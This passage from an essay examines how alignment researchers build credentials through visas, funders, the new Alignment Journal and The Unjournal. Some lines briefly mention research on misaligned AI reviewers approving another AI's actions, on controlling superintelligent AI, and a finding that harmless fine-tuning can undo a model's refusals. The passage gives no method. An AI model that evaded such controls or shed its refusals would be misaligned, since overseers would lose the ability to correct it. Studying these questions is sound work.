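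Meeting three criteria does not guarantee approval, because the officer usually then considers whether the evidence as a whole shows that the applicant has the required standing. One workshop paper, a handful of reviews and some warm letters might meet three criteria and still seem weak. Formal publication helps at this stage because the officer can look up a conference's acceptance rate but needs an expert to explain a preprint.

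Britain's Global Talent visa gives experts a larger part in the decision. An applicant without a listed prize generally needs an endorsement, which researchers can get from a body such as the Royal Society or the Royal Academy of Engineering. Reviewers for these bodies can judge a preprint on its merits, although they may also ask why it has not been peer reviewed. Applicants for this full review need a doctorate or equivalent research experience, and a letter from an eminent person in their field. People with certain academic jobs, fellowships or research grants can use quicker routes, but those usually involve a recognised institution. A separate route for digital technology may suit a researcher whose main achievement is widely used software.

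A visa can therefore make formal publication worthwhile for a researcher who otherwise has little reason to pursue it. If she thinks she may want to move to the United States in two years, she could submit her best result to a main conference now and start reviewing papers. If she waited until a company offered her a job, she would depend on how much weight an immigration officer gives to arXiv preprints.

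### Relying on people who already know the work

The experts who decide on grants and nonprofit jobs can judge work regardless of where it appeared, but they may be reluctant to spend time on a stranger. Alex Altair found at Dovetail that vetting strangers takes extra work, and that a small team with hundreds of applicants can't investigate all of them.

Some funders use personal networks to find people. In *We want the world's top talent at the helm*, Coefficient Giving says it expects many of its most promising founders to come through talent scouts, paid referrals, events and its own networking, though it also takes applications from the public. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes an earlier scheme that chose about five evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and people who could give references. Relying on networks makes it quicker to check whether someone is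 honest and competent, but a researcher in Nairobi or Warsaw with no friends in the field may need much better work to get the same attention as someone who socializes with people in the field in Berkeley.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. When the LTFF said that Lightcone would waive its fees on the fund's money, a reader replied that fees were the smaller problem, because many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people awarding the grants. The reader thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. Applicants without such connections might find it harder to accept.

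A record that only a few funders understand can also lose much of its value when those funders leave. Parikh did not want to hand the LTFF's name to a new team because he thought the fund's reputation mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. A researcher's standing with funders can depend on particular people in the same way. If the two grantmakers who admired her posts move to other jobs, their successors may see a CV with no employer, no degree in the subject and no reviewed papers. Her old supporters can still recommend her, but she has to persuade the new people almost from the beginning. Even one conference paper would give them evidence that did not depend on anyone's memory.

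Reading or testing a researcher's work is a better way to judge her than looking at where it appeared. A grantmaker can run her code, ask why she chose a particular control, or pay her to spend a day on a related problem. A conference acceptance means that a few reviewers liked one finished paper, which may owe a lot to her co-authors, so it is weak evidence of how she would approach the next question.

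Research on hiring gives this argument moderate support. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review put the correlation between work-sample tests and later job performance at 0.54. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues corrected some of the statistical methods and lowered the estimate to about 0.33, which is still among the higher figures for any selection method but means that the tests account for only about 11% of the variation in performance. These studies covered many kinds of job and did not compare work samples with the conferences where candidates had published. Research is also harder to sample than most work, because it may take months to see that an idea is good, and a short test mostly measures how well someone carries out an idea they are given.

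Nobody in alignment seems to have scored applicants' work samples and publication records separately and checked which better predicted the quality of their research two years later. MATS or one of the larger funders could do this with applications they already hold, though they would learn little about the people they turned down unless they followed them too. For now, funders have decent reasons to trust a good work sample over a conference's name, but much weaker reasons to trust an acquaintance's recommendation over a stranger's work sample. A short paid test would often cost less than the grant itself.

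## The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, an online journal specialising in theoretical alignment, has been open to submissions since 22 October 2026. It pays its reviewers and publishes a reviewer's summary with each accepted paper. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay manage it. Its legal home is Principles of Intelligence, the parent organisation of the PIBBSS research fellowship, though the founders expect to set up an independent nonprofit later. The journal offers formal publication and expert review to researchers who have only forum posts and preprints.

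### From a forum proposal to open submissions

Alignment researchers had discussed a journal for years. In 2018, LessWrong's team chose to build a forum instead, and a later post on that forum, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, argued for having a journal as well. Its author expected readers to worry about "publish or perish", the pressure on academics to keep producing papers, but argued that employers and funders create this pressure and that the big alignment institutions did not seem to apply it. But if those institutions don't ask for publications, a journal article will do little for the career of someone who stays at one of them.

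A commenter with a few peer-reviewed physics papers doubted that a journal would improve the research either. The only useful reviewer comment they had ever received pointed out a typo in an equation, and the rest were about whether the work deserved to be published. The commenter conceded that physicists might simply do peer review badly.

In 2025, ILIAD, which organises conferences on the mathematics of alignment, ran a practical trial by producing reviewed proceedings for that year's meeting, ODYSSEY. The organisers offered to pay reviewers and asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a public summary. They chose what to review by asking whether a topic was worth studying and whether another venue could review it much better, so they preferred to leave almost all interpretability papers to existing journals. But they were keen to see a paper comparing the many definitions of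 "agent", which a conference might have rejected as not new enough.

Riedel and MacKinlay announced the journal in early 2026. *An Alignment Journal* (Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, April 2026) described its planned features and policies. The journal began with four advisers. The founders later added three more, recruited eight senior editors and invited submissions from researchers whose papers they had selected. The blog post *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 22 October 2026) opened submissions to everyone.

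That day, the Alignment Journal's homepage listed four papers under review and no accepted ones. One is about when a panel of AI reviewers, each possibly misaligned, can safely approve another AI's actions. Another models how pursuing an imperfect stand-in for human values can end in catastrophe. A third extends a proof that capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings, and the fourth surveys the weaknesses of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The editors wanted nine reviewers for the four papers but had found only three, and two of the papers had none.

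The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but they did not expect to be that fast at first. The journal has not yet accepted any papers, so it is too early to tell how close it will come to that goal.

### What the founders think is wrong with existing venues

According to the Alignment Journal's April plan, each of the usual places to publish alignment research has a different weakness. Traditional journals cover the disciplines that alignment draws on, but they are slow, expensive and conservative, and often lack expertise in the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences are faster, but the founders think they overemphasize short-term improvements in AI capabilities and rely on rushed, poorly motivated reviewers. Forums and preprint servers are the fastest, but only a few popular pieces get close scrutiny and most get very little.

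The founders also complain that workshops are expensive to attend, filter papers poorly and "do not provide formal publications for career progression". The last point is true of most workshops, though a few at NeurIPS, such as NeurReps and UniReps, have published archival proceedings. A non-archival paper can still help a student who has no other reviewed work, but an assistant professor needs work that a college committee will accept as finished.

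This diagnosis comes from people with a new product to offer, and they give little data to support it. But others close to the field have reached a similar view of conference reviewing. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) publishes the papers from an annual conference on reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems through rewards. Its organisers used to assign all the reviewers at once, and found that availability often mattered more than expertise. On 29 October they announced that authors could now submit at any time of year. Authors whose papers are accepted by a set date, probably around May 2027, will still present them at the next conference.

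The Alignment Journal has no conference. Its founders did not want authors to wait for an annual deadline, and they thought organising an event would distract from reviewing. They also wanted to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, whereas a conference can draw heavily on people who submit papers. They hope that paying reviewers for speed and setting deadlines for awards will replace the pressure of a conference deadline. The choice disadvantages computer scientists, because their departments often value a leading conference at least as highly as a journal, and the best-known ranking in their field counts only conference papers.

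### Which features help authors and which help readers

| Feature | What an author's career gains | What readers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Archival status | A formal publication | One definitive version to cite |
| DOI for each paper, serial number for the journal | A record that databases can identify | A link that lasts |
| Required preprint | Attention before the decision | A free copy months earlier |
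| Published reviewer summary | An expert's account of the work, including its faults | Help in deciding whether to read the paper |
| Awards for the best papers | A distinction that outsiders can understand | A short list of papers to read first |
| Paid reviewers | Quicker and better comments, if payment works | More careful checking, if payment works |

Archival status is the journal feature that matters most to a university, but it also prevents an author from publishing the same paper at NeurIPS. She can submit a much deeper version of an earlier workshop or conference paper if she tells the editors and explains the differences. New theoretical results might add enough, but proofs left out of the conference paper would not.

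Submissions must already be posted as preprints on arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. A LessWrong post or a copy on Zenodo does not qualify. Independent researchers who can't find an endorser for arXiv may therefore be unable to submit, unless their paper suits one of the other four servers. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server refuses, such as surveys and position papers, which arXiv's computer science section won't post until they have passed peer review.

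The preprint must also name its authors, so reviewers can easily find out who wrote it. Unknown authors therefore lose the protection that double-blind conferences try to provide.

A rejection may be public too. The journal lists papers on its website once they have passed the editors' first check, so that suitable people can volunteer to review them. If a paper disappears from the list and is never published, readers can infer that the editors rejected it or the author withdrew it. The list has only four papers, so a disappearance would be easy to notice. The founders recognise that listing papers this way may put some authors off, but say that most of the feedback on the idea has been positive.

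The reviewer summary, which the founders first called a reviewer abstract, is probably the most useful feature for readers. An accept-or-reject decision leaves out nearly everything the reviewers learned. The summary is meant to explain in one to three paragraphs what the paper adds, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. Authors do not have to agree with the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the editors can't settle on acceptable wording. The founders had feared arguments about the summaries at ODYSSEY but say there were very few.

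The ODYSSEY summaries are frank. In a signed summary of a paper on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, Daniel Herrmann explained why a definition of a "fair" decision problem could help the field, but warned that the formalism was dense and that the theorems relied on strong assumptions. An anonymous reviewer called the result of a paper on randomly initialised neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful.

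A specialist would think no worse of either paper, but a historian on a college tenure committee who can't follow the mathematics might remember only the words "fairly straightforward". She could also learn from Herrmann's summary why the decision theory paper matters, as she would from a good outside letter. So whether a summary helps a candidate will depend on who wrote it, and perhaps on whether the department chair can put the criticisms in context.

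Reviewers can also benefit. The journal plans to name them by default when it accepts a paper, and a reviewer may sign the summary. An independent researcher who wants an American visa would then have public proof that she had judged other people's work. If the journal rejects the paper she reviewed, she will need a letter from the editors instead.

### What a review pays

In April the Alignment Journal gave this formula as a possible starting point:

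pay = quality × ($100 + $20 per page) + $100 per week early + $300 for writing the summary

Quality is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for any other. Appendices do not count as pages, and reviewers are early if they finish before a four-week deadline. For a paper of 20 pages, the formula gives:

| Review | Calculation | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on time | $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 |
| Standard, one week early | $500 + $100 | $600 |
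| Excellent, two weeks early, with the summary | 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 | $1,500 |

ODYSSEY's rates were lower and did not depend on length or speed. It paid $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for the summary. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so each paper cost roughly $850 with the summary. The founders considered about $3,000 a paper reasonable for the new journal, where two excellent reviews of a 20-page paper, both two weeks early and one with the summary, would cost $2,700.

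Those were proposals. In October the Alignment Journal said on its homepage that it pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, but it gave no amounts. The founders had warned that they would change or scrap the scheme if it had bad effects, so reviewers should ask for the current rates before agreeing to review.

The founders estimate that a typical American paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on reviewing it would be 1.5% to 6% of the total. It is less clear whether paying reviewers leads to better reviews. ODYSSEY's reviewers sent their first reports promptly but answered the authors slowly after the conference. This might mean that the journal should pay for the whole conversation, or only that people work faster before a deadline. When the founders described the trial in April, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the arrangement.

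The journal's payments for reviews could matter to an independent researcher. Ten excellent reviews a year at $1,500 each would bring in $15,000, more than a third of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. But nobody could count on that many from a journal with four papers, and the founders suggest that researchers spend at most a quarter of their working hours on reviewing.

Some people can't take the money, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and foreign students on certain American visas. They can ask the journal to give it to a charity, but the founders accept that this is a much weaker incentive. Editors may also be tempted to call a friend's review excellent. The founders also mention the risk that, in a field where many people know one another, outsiders might see the payments as another way for colleagues to share out donors' money.

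AI reviews are far cheaper. The Alignment Journal's post on adapting to AI describes an experiment by AAAI, a large AI conference, which gave an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting. The reviews cost less than $1 a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures, including detecting technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

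The founders will let reviewers use AI. After reviewers submit their own reports, the founders may also give them one from a specialised AI service, which costs about $30 a paper. If AI can find most of the errors, the journal will mainly be paying people to judge whether a result matters and to put their names to that judgement. Those are also the parts of a review that a tenure committee is most likely to value.

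### What the journal turns away

The Alignment Journal is for papers whose main claim would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. This can be a theorem, a formal framework, a proof that something is impossible, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test a claim of this kind. Papers must be correct and improve understanding, and each should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. That last test is stricter than the equivalent one at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which a paper passes if some readers would be interested in it.

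The editors will normally reject the following without review:

- benchmark and dataset papers
- tests of what models can do or tend to do, if they come without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- methods of attack and defence that do not engage with theory
- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
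- surveys without deep synthesis

For now, they are also unlikely to review work on AI governance or on how people interact with AI.

Many alignment researchers produce little besides ordinary experimental papers. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers from three leading companies, and 69 of them were about training from human feedback, interpretability, robustness or tests for dangerous abilities. Some of the 69 surely contain enough theory for the journal, but its scope excludes ordinary experimental papers in all of these areas.

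The researcher who found that harmless training can undo a model's refusals would probably have the same trouble, because her result is a method of attack. The journal welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, but a few hours of extra training on one model may not qualify. She would have a much better case if she could explain why the refusals disappear and prove when this will happen to other models. That could take a year, and a main conference might accept the experiment as it is.

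The journal is a much better fit for the theorists who now post on the Alignment Forum because conferences want experiments. They have had the fewest places to publish, and some work in mathematics or philosophy departments that expect journal articles, but even they can't submit everything. When the founders announced the journal, a commenter who considered very speculative philosophy essential to alignment asked about it. The founders replied that they needed editors who could judge such work, and that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. They also had no plans yet to publish replications of experiments, although they were keen on refutations and other negative results.

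### Where would the prestige come from?

A new journal has no ranking or impact factor and is not on the approved lists that some countries use. A department that only requires articles in a peer-reviewed archival journal should be able to count a paper from the journal's first issue. Evaluators who use their own judgement may give the paper little weight until they have heard of the journal, and a Scopus search won't find it until Scopus covers the journal.

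MacKinlay and colleagues include the economics of status in their explanation of how the journal is supposed to do good, and they discuss prestige as an externality of publishing, an effect on people other than those making the decision. In the Alignment Journal's April plan, the founders hope to match the prestige of the machine learning conferences without rejecting most submissions. They would keep the standard for acceptance modest and use awards to attract the best research, giving some when a paper is accepted and others, such as a paper of the year, later.

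This is sensible for a journal that receives few papers and would impress nobody by rejecting most of them, but a committee will learn less from acceptance alone. The founders also admit that much of the prestige would then come from an editorial decision that is less transparent than ordinary review and harder to appeal. In the Alignment Journal's post on AI, they doubt that a new journal's badges for good reviewers will count for much, and expect signed summaries to count for more. I expect that awards won't count for much at first either, since a dean who has never heard of the journal has no reason to be impressed by its paper of the year.

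The editors' reputations may help sooner. The senior board includes professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, whom a dean can easily look up. The advisers include Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026. But advisers do not normally handle papers, so their involvement is weak evidence of how carefully a particular paper was reviewed.

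Robert Reason, in *How Nature Became a 'Prestige' Journal*, attributes *Nature*'s survival after 1869 to a rich publisher's patronage, elite networks, fast publication and an ability to reach readers abroad. The Alignment Journal also has donors and well-connected editors, and it aims to publish quickly. But *Nature* is famous partly because so many of its contemporaries failed, including some with respectable backers. The Alignment Journal's main donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has paid for its first year, but journals usually take much longer than a year to gain prestige.

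A new venue may also compete with existing ones for researchers' time. Someone who spends a week reviewing for the journal has less time to review for NeurIPS or comment on forum posts, and the six empty reviewer places in October suggest that willing experts were in short supply. Payment would ease the shortage if it attracted people who would otherwise not review alignment papers, such as mathematicians and economists. This would also serve Krueger's aim of reaching useful people outside the field. If the journal mostly pays the same few theorists, it will only shift their effort from other venues.

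Readers should lose less, because papers will normally be on a preprint server where they already look. The founders accept that the project could waste researchers' time or get in the way of similar efforts. They have promised to publish figures on speed and reviewers' workload, and to continue only if the community finds the journal useful.

For now, the journal's earliest authors carry most of the risk. An assistant professor three years from a tenure decision should probably send her best theorem to an established venue and a later one to the Alignment Journal. A theorist with a secure job at a nonprofit has less to lose and may care more about getting knowledgeable reviewers.

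### The Unjournal

The Unjournal gives researchers expert evaluations without publishing their papers. The economist David Reinstein started it with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022, mainly to evaluate quantitative research in economics, policy and social science. He has also co-written several of the Alignment Journal's posts. *Evaluation (refereeing)* explains that The Unjournal pays its evaluators and "only links, rates, and evaluates" work that others host. An author can have a paper evaluated and still send it to a journal.

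The Unjournal argues in *Global priorities* that people usually judge a paper by the prestige of the journal that published it, although they rarely know why the journal accepted it. The author may have had good connections or a clever submission strategy. A public evaluation gives reasons for its judgment, as the Alignment Journal's summaries should. Grantmakers and nonprofit employers could find such an evaluation useful. It is less helpful when an application form asks for peer-reviewed publications, because the evaluated paper is still a preprint.

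Separating evaluation from publication doesn't guarantee that work is evaluated quickly. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord posted an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum arguing that one popular way of improving AI models was very inefficient. He estimated some of the numbers from charts whose axes were partly hidden. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) described the post as well suited to an independent check. Six months after the post appeared, nobody had published a check, and the team was asking whether it was too late for one. The Alignment Journal would have expected Ord to turn the post into a paper first, but the lack of a paper didn't cause this delay.

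AI may eventually make such checks quicker. Reinstein and his colleagues built a prototype that uses language models to help choose which research to evaluate. They also compared AI ratings with human ones, and the strongest models' ratings matched those of human evaluators about as closely as the evaluators' ratings matched each other. The comparison covered only about 33 to 45 pairs of evaluations, so the result is very uncertain.

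In April 2026, more than a year after making AI a priority, The Unjournal's team was still deciding what to do about it. The team asked whether to cover technical safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal. The Unjournal's most relevant evaluations so far covered work on economic growth, forecasts of existential risk, and a survey of expert opinion on AI governance. The Unjournal is therefore of little use to an alignment theorist now, but it may suit a governance researcher whose paper the Alignment Journal would reject.
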